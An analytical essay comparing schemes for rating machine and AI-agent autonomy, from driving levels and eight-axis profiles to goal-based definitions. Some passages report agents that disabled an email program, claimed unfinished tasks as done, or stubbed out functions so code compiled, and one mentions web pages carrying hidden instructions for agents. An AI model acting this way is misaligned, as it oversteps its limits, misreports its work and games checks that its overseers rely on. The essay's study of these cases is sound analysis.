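| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 1.25 |
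| 2 | 0.25 | 40 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 60 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |

A level 4 car has 80% of a level 5 car's autonomy on one calibration and 5% on the other. The levels keep the same order on both, but the distances between them are arbitrary. The top score also depends on a choice. A car that never needed help would have an M_I of zero, which would make the formula divide by zero, so Antsaklis sets the minimum at 0.1.

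Test results can replace some of these invented numbers. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) groups work tasks by complexity and calculates an agent's success rate at each level k:

SR(k) = (tasks completed at complexity k) / (all tasks at complexity k)

The study treats autonomy as the complexity an agent can reliably handle without help. An agent that completes nine of ten simple tasks and three of ten complex ones scores 0.9 and 0.3, so how autonomous it is depends on how much failure an employer will accept. Lassiter and Bent, following Feng and colleagues, would call this capability rather than autonomy.

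### Eight scores instead of one

The classification scheme INSYTE gives a system a profile instead of a level. Porter and colleagues score the system from 0 to 5 on each of eight axes and plot the scores on a radar chart. One of their worked examples is CLARA, a program that phones patients, for instance to check for complications after surgery. Version 1 follows a script. Version 2 uses a language model with written instructions, and version 3 combines language models with fixed rules. Version 4 consists of several agents that can also order tests, book scans and prescribe medicine.

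| Axis | What a high score means | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Few explicit rules about how to do the job | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Adaptiveness | Copes with uncertainty and change | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Breadth | Many kinds of task | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Depth | Complex tasks with many steps | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Environmental diversity | Many things and people to deal with | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
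| Environmental dynamism | Surroundings change fast, often or a lot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Independence from intervention | Little need for people to step in | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Independence from oversight | Little monitoring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Unlike a single level, the profile shows that version 4 can do the most but works under the closest monitoring, because clinicians must review what it does with tests and prescriptions. However, some pairs of systems can't be ranked against each other, as with the profiles of yes-or-no properties. Version 4, for example, is above version 1 on seven axes and below it on the eighth.

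Porter and colleagues give a reason for each score, so readers can check them, and some look doubtful. The first three versions score 4 on independence from intervention because a clinician chooses whom to call and follows up on problems, but doesn't intervene during the call. Version 4 scores 5, a level meant for systems that work without any human intervention, even though it has the same arrangement and a clinician must also sign off on tasks such as prescriptions. Perhaps Porter and colleagues counted the sign-off as oversight, but that would explain only why the score didn't fall, not why it rose.

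The underspecification scores for versions 2 and 3 also seem reversed. Version 3 scores higher even though it has a backbone of explicit rules, while version 2 has minimal rules and learned most of its conversation from data.

Sixteen people who work with AI systems tried INSYTE on systems from their own fields, and 15 thought it could be useful in their work. Porter and colleagues clarified the descriptions after the first seven had tried it, and all nine people in the second round found the process manageable. The questionnaire covered ease and usefulness, and Porter and colleagues don't report whether two people would give the same system the same profile. One participant found it tricky to choose between levels, and another wasn't sure whether the user of a decision-support tool was part of the system. Porter and colleagues suggest that an assessor who can't decide between two levels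 might choose the higher one, to avoid underestimating the risks.

### A placement that depends on one clause

More precise definitions don't always make a placement easier. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts the driving levels to artificial teammates:

| Level | What the agent does | Mirsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Repeats a fixed task | A factory arm that carries on even if a part is missing |
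| L1 | Supports what a person is doing | A grammar checker that suggests corrections |
| L2 | Works alone on well-defined sub-tasks | A robot vacuum cleaner that needs help with new obstacles |
| L3 | Works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand back control | A surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls a surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
| L4 | Works alone continuously, though a person can override it | A warehouse robot in a fenced area |
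| L5 | Works alone in all conditions | A system that runs a farm's planting, watering and harvesting |

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) applied this scale to six AI agents that twenty researchers tried to trick or break over two weeks. The agents ran around the clock on their own virtual machines, with email accounts, long-term memory and permission to run any command. Judged by these permissions, they resemble L4, because they could act continuously and their owners could override them.

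Shapira and colleagues put their agents at L2 because they read the clause about handing back control as requiring an agent to monitor its own limits and call for help at the right time, which their agents didn't do reliably. One agent lacked a tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several other cases, agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

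Mirsky defines L3 more loosely, as having "the autonomy to decide when to transfer control back to a human", and doesn't mention how well the agent must decide. Shapira and colleagues report that their agents answered routine emails themselves and passed suspicious ones to their owners, which might be enough for L3 on this looser reading. The stricter reading presumably fits the scale's purpose, since Mirsky is a coauthor of *Agents of Chaos*. But an assessor with only the definition could reasonably have chosen either level.

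The clause also makes asking for help a sign of more autonomy, but on Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles, an agent that consults its user more ranks lower. The same agents could also edit their own operating instructions, which might count as the self-modification at the top of Gipiškis and colleagues' scale.

### How long agents work alone

Companies that run agents can measure how long the agents work before someone steps in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures turns in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

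Turn length depends on the agent, its permissions and its users. A faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn without being less independent, and a more ambitious request makes the turn longer. Anthropic found that the longest turns grew smoothly and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' growing trust and improvements to the product contributed to the growth.

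Other figures in the same study mostly describe users' habits. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Taken alone, the approval and interruption rates would lead to opposite conclusions about which group gave the agent more autonomy. Anthropic attributes both differences to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every step.

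An agent also looks more autonomous when its user knows the subject better, because it takes more actions after each request. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, a request from a novice led to about 5 actions and one from an expert to about 12. Some of this gap comes from differences in the work. After adjusting for the kind of task, its value, the model and other factors, each step on a five-point scale of expertise increased the number of actions by 9%, or about 41% from novice to expert.

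Anthropic also had Claude rate the autonomy of nearly a million individual actions on a scale of 1 to 10. Sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2, although retrieving the records carried more risk. Privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying data by hand, so these scores depend heavily on one model's judgment.

Permissions are easier to isolate. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on AI agents for chemistry, proposes a rate of mandatory human intervention:

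R_H = N_gate / N_decision

N_gate is the number of points where a person must approve, and N_decision is the number of decisions that matter. A workflow with 12 such decisions and 3 required approvals has a rate of 0.25. The rate doesn't depend on how good the agent is or whether people read what they approve. The paper pairs it with the share of attempts in which the agent completes a whole cycle of work, which is more informative about the agent itself.

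Another approach is to fix the permission and count the operator's interventions afterward. In *HERA* (2026), a test of an agent that measures quantum devices, the operator grants autonomy with a set phrase. Any later message from the operator counts as an intervention, however minor, unless it only repeats an earlier one after an outage. Time spent waiting for a person is excluded, so a slow reply doesn't make the agent seem to work alone for longer. Like Kugele and colleagues' ratio, the count ignores what the messages contain. The operator's ruling that some leakage was acceptable counts the same as a passing remark, even though the agent continued only after receiving it.

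## Where the levels fail to separate autonomy from automation

Most schemes come with examples that their designers picked to illustrate the levels, so the examples usually fit. Ranking the same set of systems under both kinds of scheme is a harder test. If the schemes separate autonomy from automation, a system that directs itself should rank above one that merely runs without help.

### Five systems on two ladders

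Simmler and Frischknecht supply a ladder of each kind, with autonomy levels based on the machine's properties and automation levels that run from 1 (the machine suggests options) to 5 (it acts without telling anyone). The five systems are:

- An alarm clock that rings at the time its owner set.
- A coin-flipping program that shows heads or tails when someone clicks a button. People use it to settle small choices and can't see its code.
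- A learning thermostat that works out when the residents are usually home. It also uses an online weather feed to learn how quickly the house cools on cold or windy days.
- An AI coding agent that edits and tests a large program for a day and then reports what it did. It has fixed parameters, no notes from earlier jobs and no internet access, and its software always gives the same output for the same request.
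- The same agent with web search.

| System | Non-transparent | Indeterminate | Adaptive | Open | Autonomy level | Automation level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm clock | No | No | No | No | 1 | 5 |
| Coin-flipping program | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 | 1 |
| Learning thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Coding agent, offline | Yes | No | No | No | 2 | 4 |
| Coding agent, online | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None | 4 |

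The alarm clock has the lowest autonomy level because its owner can tell from the setting exactly when it will ring. But it has the highest automation level because it needs no human help once it is set, which is also why it ranks high on Kugele and colleagues' scale.

The coin-flipping program matches Simmler and Frischknecht's example for autonomy level 3, a program with a deliberate chance factor. If its code were published, it would have no autonomy level, like the lottery program. Its automation level is 1 because it only suggests an answer, which people can ignore.

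The thermostat's placement at level 5 is the easiest to challenge. Residents can't trace how it decides, the same room temperature at 7 a.m. may switch the heating on one month and not the next, and the thermostat clearly learns. But its weather feed may not make it open. Simmler and Frischknecht put programs that read one specific outside variable at level 3, and the temperature from a single weather service looks like such a variable. Their example for level 5, though, is a learning system that gets new learning data from an internet database, which is how this thermostat uses the feed. A strict assessor could choose level 4, which is still well above the coding agent.

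Nobody can trace how the agent's neural network chose a line of code, but offline the same request always produces the same code, so the agent is at level 2. It may change its approach after a failed test, but the change doesn't outlast the job and so probably doesn't count as learning. Web search makes the agent open, and its output then varies with the pages it finds, but it still doesn't learn, so it doesn't fit any level.

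The results are close to the reverse of what most people would expect. An agent that can plan and carry out a day's programming ranks below a coin-flipping program and three levels below a thermostat. Giving the agent more freedom to find information removes it from the ladder instead of moving it up. The automation ladder doesn't rank the agent first either, because the clock and the thermostat run without sending reports to anyone.

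The autonomy levels also get wrong how hard it is for people to trace and predict a machine, which Simmler and Frischknecht could reply is all they were meant to measure, rather than ability. At any moment the thermostat can only switch the heating on or leave it off, so a resident who guesses will often be right. The offline agent might write any of countless programs, and nobody could guess its code without running the agent first. The question about output concerns whether a result is repeatable, which is different from whether anyone can predict it.

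### Half a million lines in eleven days

One software project shows how much a coding agent can do and how hard it is to assign the agent a level of autonomy. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. Working with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Sumner replaced the 535,496 lines of Zig with a Rust version in 11 days, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

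In each loop of the work, one instance of Claude wrote or fixed some code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first instance's reasoning. At the peak, about 64 instances ran at once. The first complete draft didn't work at all, and at one stage the new code had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the instances divided among themselves. By the end, the code passed all of Bun's existing tests. Sumner later counted 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed.

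Sumner describes "closely monitoring" the instances, although at their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far more than one person could read. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* also stresses that the job took much more than typing a single prompt. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before it wrote any code, then tried the process on 3 files before running it on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output for problems and usually corrected the instructions that had produced a fault instead of the code itself.

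The project's automation level depends on which task the assessor rates. It is at least 4 for a single edit, because the instances made and reviewed thousands of changes without asking anyone. It is 2 for replacing the old Bun with the new one, because the new version did not replace the main one until Sumner merged it.

The autonomy level depends partly on whether the model learned, and Sumner does not say whether its parameters changed during the work. All the changes Sumner describes were outside the model, in its prompts, its workflows and the guide files the instances consulted. Models normally keep the same parameters while in use, so this one probably did too. However, Sumner used the pre-release model for "much of" the rewrite, which leaves it unclear what did the rest. Switching to another model would change the parameters without the system having learned anything.

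If the guide files count as saved notes, the system was adaptive even with fixed parameters. Claude wrote those files, but Sumner asked for them and supplied many of the corrections, so part of the learning involved a person. An assessor could defend level 3 for the model alone and level 4 for the model with its files.

The agents' ability to check their own work probably mattered most, but neither ladder includes a question about it. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and they worked equally well on the old code and the new because they are written in a different language from both. Without them, the same model with the same permissions would have needed a person to check whether each part worked.

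### Neither sufficient nor clearly necessary

The levels put the thermostat and the coding agent in the wrong order because none of the four properties is enough to make a machine autonomous. A sealed coffee machine is opaque to its users, the coin-flipping program has indeterminate output, the spam filter learns, and an airport display can show flights from airlines that didn't exist when engineers built it. None of these machines is autonomous, including the coin-flipping program, because random output isn't self-direction.

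Having all four properties may not be enough for autonomy either. The thermostat has them, yet it only works toward the comfort its residents want. If it counts as autonomous about when to heat the house, it might differ from an automated thermostat only in having learned its schedule instead of following one that a resident typed in.

Definitions of autonomy differ on whether any of the properties is necessary. In a report on autonomous systems, the Royal Academy of Engineering distinguishes automatic systems such as elevators, which carry out fixed functions, from autonomous systems, which adapt and learn. Sifakis, by contrast, counts self-adaptation as only one of five aspects of autonomy, and a system could have others without it.

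Opacity and indeterminate output are even harder to defend as requirements for autonomy. A robot doesn't direct itself any less when people can follow every step of its reasoning. Not everyone thinks an autonomous system must be unpredictable, either. Covrigaru and Lindsay titled a 1991 article *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*.

Researchers disagree about whether openness counts for or against autonomy. Simmler and Frischknecht treat it as the mark of the highest level. Lodwich (2016), in the opinion paper *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy*, starts from the biological idea that an autonomous system maintains its own structure in a changing environment. Ideally, outside influences can't take control of how such a system works, so openness is a risk it has to manage. This is plausible because the coding agent, once it can search the web, may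 find a page where a stranger has hidden instructions meant to mislead AI agents. If it follows them, its greater openness has left it with less control over what it does.

The Bun project involved another trade-off that a single rank hides. About two minutes into the first full run, some instances disrupted the others by using commands that set aside or discarded work in progress. Sumner had the workflow forbid those commands, along with anything slow. Each instance then had less freedom, but the group could get much further without help. A rank for the whole system would have to go down because of the new restrictions or up because of the longer unaided work, so it could not reflect both changes.

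Separate scores avoid this problem but create another, which is the number of possible profiles. Porter and colleagues' scheme has eight axes with six possible scores on each, which allows 6⁸ = 1,679,616 profiles. Even if most of these never occur, a ladder with six levels probably has to treat many different systems as equal.

### Goals of its own

Simmler and Frischknecht report that writers on autonomy usually require an autonomous being to develop alternatives and act on its own preferences, but none of their own four questions is about preferences. The main alternative to property-based levels defines autonomy solely by whether a machine's goals, or the norms by which it acts, are its own.

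Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, give the most exact version. They sort everything into three nested classes:

| Class | What it has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Attributes and possible actions | A coffee cup on a shelf |
| Agent | Also at least one goal, which may be someone else's | The same cup holding someone's coffee |
| Autonomous agent | Also at least one motivation | A person, or a robot that generates its own goals |

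A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, such as coffee staying in a cup. Luck and d'Inverno call the cup an agent only because it serves a purpose, and it becomes a mere object again when nobody is using it. A motivation is a desire or preference that can give rise to goals. Their example is greed, which may lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank but doesn't itself describe a particular state of the world.

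The argument for motivations is that borrowed goals must originate with some agent. The cup's goal comes from the coffee drinker. If every goal were borrowed, the chain would never end, so it must stop at agents that generate their own goals, and these are the autonomous ones.

This account fits the five systems well, because the clock, the coin-flipping program, the thermostat and both versions of the coding agent all serve purposes that someone else gave them. They differ greatly in ability and how much help they need, but adding randomness, learning or web access doesn't give any of them a purpose of its own. The Bun agents could work for days, but Sumner chose the target language, the translation method and the test of success.

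Needing help is different from lacking autonomy. In the chapter *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe distinguish two meanings of autonomy: independence from others, which comes in degrees, and the ability to generate goals, which is absolute, so a system either has it or doesn't. A patient who decides to follow a doctor's orders gives up some independence but remains autonomous in the second sense, because the decision was the patient's own. Human-role ladders measure only independence. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) observe that this is close to what engineers often mean by autonomy, which is a machine's self-sufficiency at some task.

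Kugele and colleagues object that Luck and d'Inverno's definition leaves out the user. This is a fair criticism of the definition as a guide to supervision, since a machine with its own goals might still need constant help. But the criticism doesn't weaken the claim that supervision and autonomy are different.

Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, keeps the idea of self-generated control but treats it as a matter of degree. Boden starts from two intuitions that seem to conflict. One is that a creature has little autonomy if its surroundings determine what it does, like an ant whose winding path is just a series of reactions to obstacles. The other is that a robot following a plan that someone put inside it is only a puppet. Boden reconciles them with three questions:

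1. How far does behavior depend on inner mechanisms shaped by the creature's past, and not just on its present surroundings?
2. How far did those mechanisms develop by themselves, and not through outside control?
3. How far can the creature reflect on them or selectively change them?

The coding agent would probably rank above the thermostat on Boden's questions, at least on the third, because the agent can review and replace a plan it has written. But the questions don't produce a single ranking, because a creature may do well on one and badly on another.

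Smithers takes a stricter view in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, arguing that an autonomous system must make its own laws and not merely regulate itself. A thermostat regulates itself by comparing the temperature with a target, but the target is a law that came from outside. Smithers complains that loose use of the word "autonomy" has deprived AI and robotics of an important concept, which they need to describe a kind of robot nobody had yet built.

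Such laws might come from a system's need to maintain itself, as in living things. *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?* (Steels, 1995) links intelligence to whether a system's behavior helps it maintain itself. A bacterium that fails to find food dies, so finding food matters to the bacterium whether or not anyone else cares. A thermostat has no comparable stake in the temperature of a house, since it works as well in a cold house as in a warm one.

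### Acquired or designed

In all these accounts, it's hard to tell whether a machine's goals are its own. Luck and d'Inverno illustrate motivation with a robot that fits tires to cars on a production line. It has three motivations: achievement (fitting tires), hunger (keeping its battery charged) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). When its battery runs low, the robot replaces the goal of fitting tires with that of recharging. They call it autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its surroundings instead of having them imposed on it.

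Such a mechanism can be simple. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe represent each motivation by three items, ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is its kind, v is its strength, and b records whether the strength is fixed. The agent can then follow whichever motivation is strongest. Suppose the robot's motivation to achieve has a fixed strength of 5, while its hunger is 10 times the fraction of the battery that is empty. When the battery is 80% full, hunger is 2, so the robot fits tires. At 40%, hunger is 6, so it recharges.

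The robot chooses between goals, but somebody chose its motivations and the numbers. It is hard to believe that an engineer who wanted tires on cars gave the robot a motivation of its own by naming that aim "achievement". The thermostat could also qualify as autonomous if its designer added a preference for comfort that grows as the room cools and a preference for thrift that grows with the price of electricity. It would then generate different target temperatures on different days. Luck and d'Inverno's formal definition would not exclude this thermostat, because the definition does not specify exactly how motivations produce goals.

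Requiring that nobody designed the motivations would exclude both machines, but it may exclude too much. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe accept that motivations can be innate. People don't choose to feel hunger, and they acquire many other preferences from parents and teachers. If an outside origin disqualified a goal, it would disqualify most human goals.

Boden's question about how the control mechanisms arose is more promising, but it is hard to answer for machines that learn or evolve. Boden describes simulated robots, modeled on insects, whose control networks evolved over many generations. If a task didn't require whiskers, a network could lose its connections to them and use the spare capacity for vision. Engineers set the task that made this arrangement successful, though none of them planned it. Developers likewise choose a language model's data and training procedure but don't write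 its parameters.

Behavior also doesn't show conclusively whether a system has a goal of its own. During the Bun project, Sumner asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, and they began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. The agents may have acquired their own goal of getting rid of error messages, or they may have pursued the goal they were given too literally. Sumner told the reviewing instances to reject long comments defending such workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours. That fits the second explanation somewhat better, but it doesn't rule out the first, since a new instruction can also suppress a goal without removing it.

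A test of autonomy based on self-maintenance allows some strange cases, though it seems not to depend on a designer's intentions. Lodwich accepts that a rock could count as autonomous, because the forces between its atoms preserve its structure against a good deal of interference. Vacuum cleaners as a kind might also qualify, because they are useful enough that people keep making new ones. Lodwich considers these results tolerable in a theory that applies to every sort of system, but they suggest that the theory doesn't address how to supervise a coding agent.

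Another practical reason engineers don't adopt the goal-based definition is that few buyers want the systems it describes. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe warn that self-generated goals could be very dangerous in a system that controls tanks or missiles. Lodwich doubts that industry will ever have a reason to build truly autonomous systems instead of highly automated products.

### Whether to abandon the levels

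If the levels measure something other than autonomy, and strict autonomy is neither common nor wanted, engineers might do better without them. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, argued for dropping them. Lodwich reports that the department warned against working on models of autonomy because they had not improved military performance. Building the best system for a chosen scenario had proved cheaper and more satisfactory, and engineers could still make systems that recover from faults or govern themselves for a time. Lodwich also noticed developers relabeling "autonomous" projects as "automatic".

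According to Pittman, Bradshaw and colleagues were more critical in 2013, considering discrete levels meaningless at best and dangerous at worst. The table illustrates the danger, since a manager who closely supervised only systems at level 4 or above would monitor the thermostat but not the offline coding agent.

Lodwich adds that a general level wrongly implies that a machine is equally capable at everything. A robot may plan a complicated route well and still be unable to recover when a wheel gets stuck. Even the driving levels, which cover only one task, have proved too coarse for some purposes. Porter and colleagues note that car makers use unofficial labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because of regulatory uncertainty about where level 3 begins.

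Those who defend levels argue that they are useful, mainly for comparing systems, planning and assigning responsibility, and rarely claim that they capture what autonomy really is. Porter and colleagues criticise single levels but acknowledge that they have long helped engineers, managers and officials compare systems and plan their development. If a company announces that it will move from one driving level to the next, its suppliers will know roughly what has to change. An eight-axis chart would give suppliers more information but would work poorly as a target.

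The argument about comparison works best for similar machines. If two cars can drive on the same roads but only one needs a driver ready to take over, a buyer can learn something important from their levels. The argument is weaker for a thermostat and a coding agent, which differ in many ways. Much of the defense therefore supports levels based on one criterion for one task, such as the driver's role in driving a car, but not a general ranking of machines.

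On responsibility, Simmler and Frischknecht argue that more automation calls for more precautions because people have less control, and that more autonomy calls for closer monitoring because people understand less of what the machine does. Pittman similarly argues that people who don't recognize in time what a system can do by itself may be unable to step in. Somebody ought to know how much people control and understand a system, and what it can do by itself. But a court deciding who was to blame for a fault in Bun would ask who approved the code, what the tests covered and whether anyone could reproduce the error, and it could not learn any of this from a system's level.

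The best argument for keeping levels is that rules need thresholds. A regulator can't write a separate rule for each of more than a million profiles, and has to decide when a system needs more testing or closer supervision. But a threshold doesn't have to be a level of overall autonomy. One rule could require new tests whenever a system learns in use, which would apply to the learning thermostat. Another could require a person's approval for any irreversible action, which would apply to the coding agent with web search, even though that agent has no place on the ladder.
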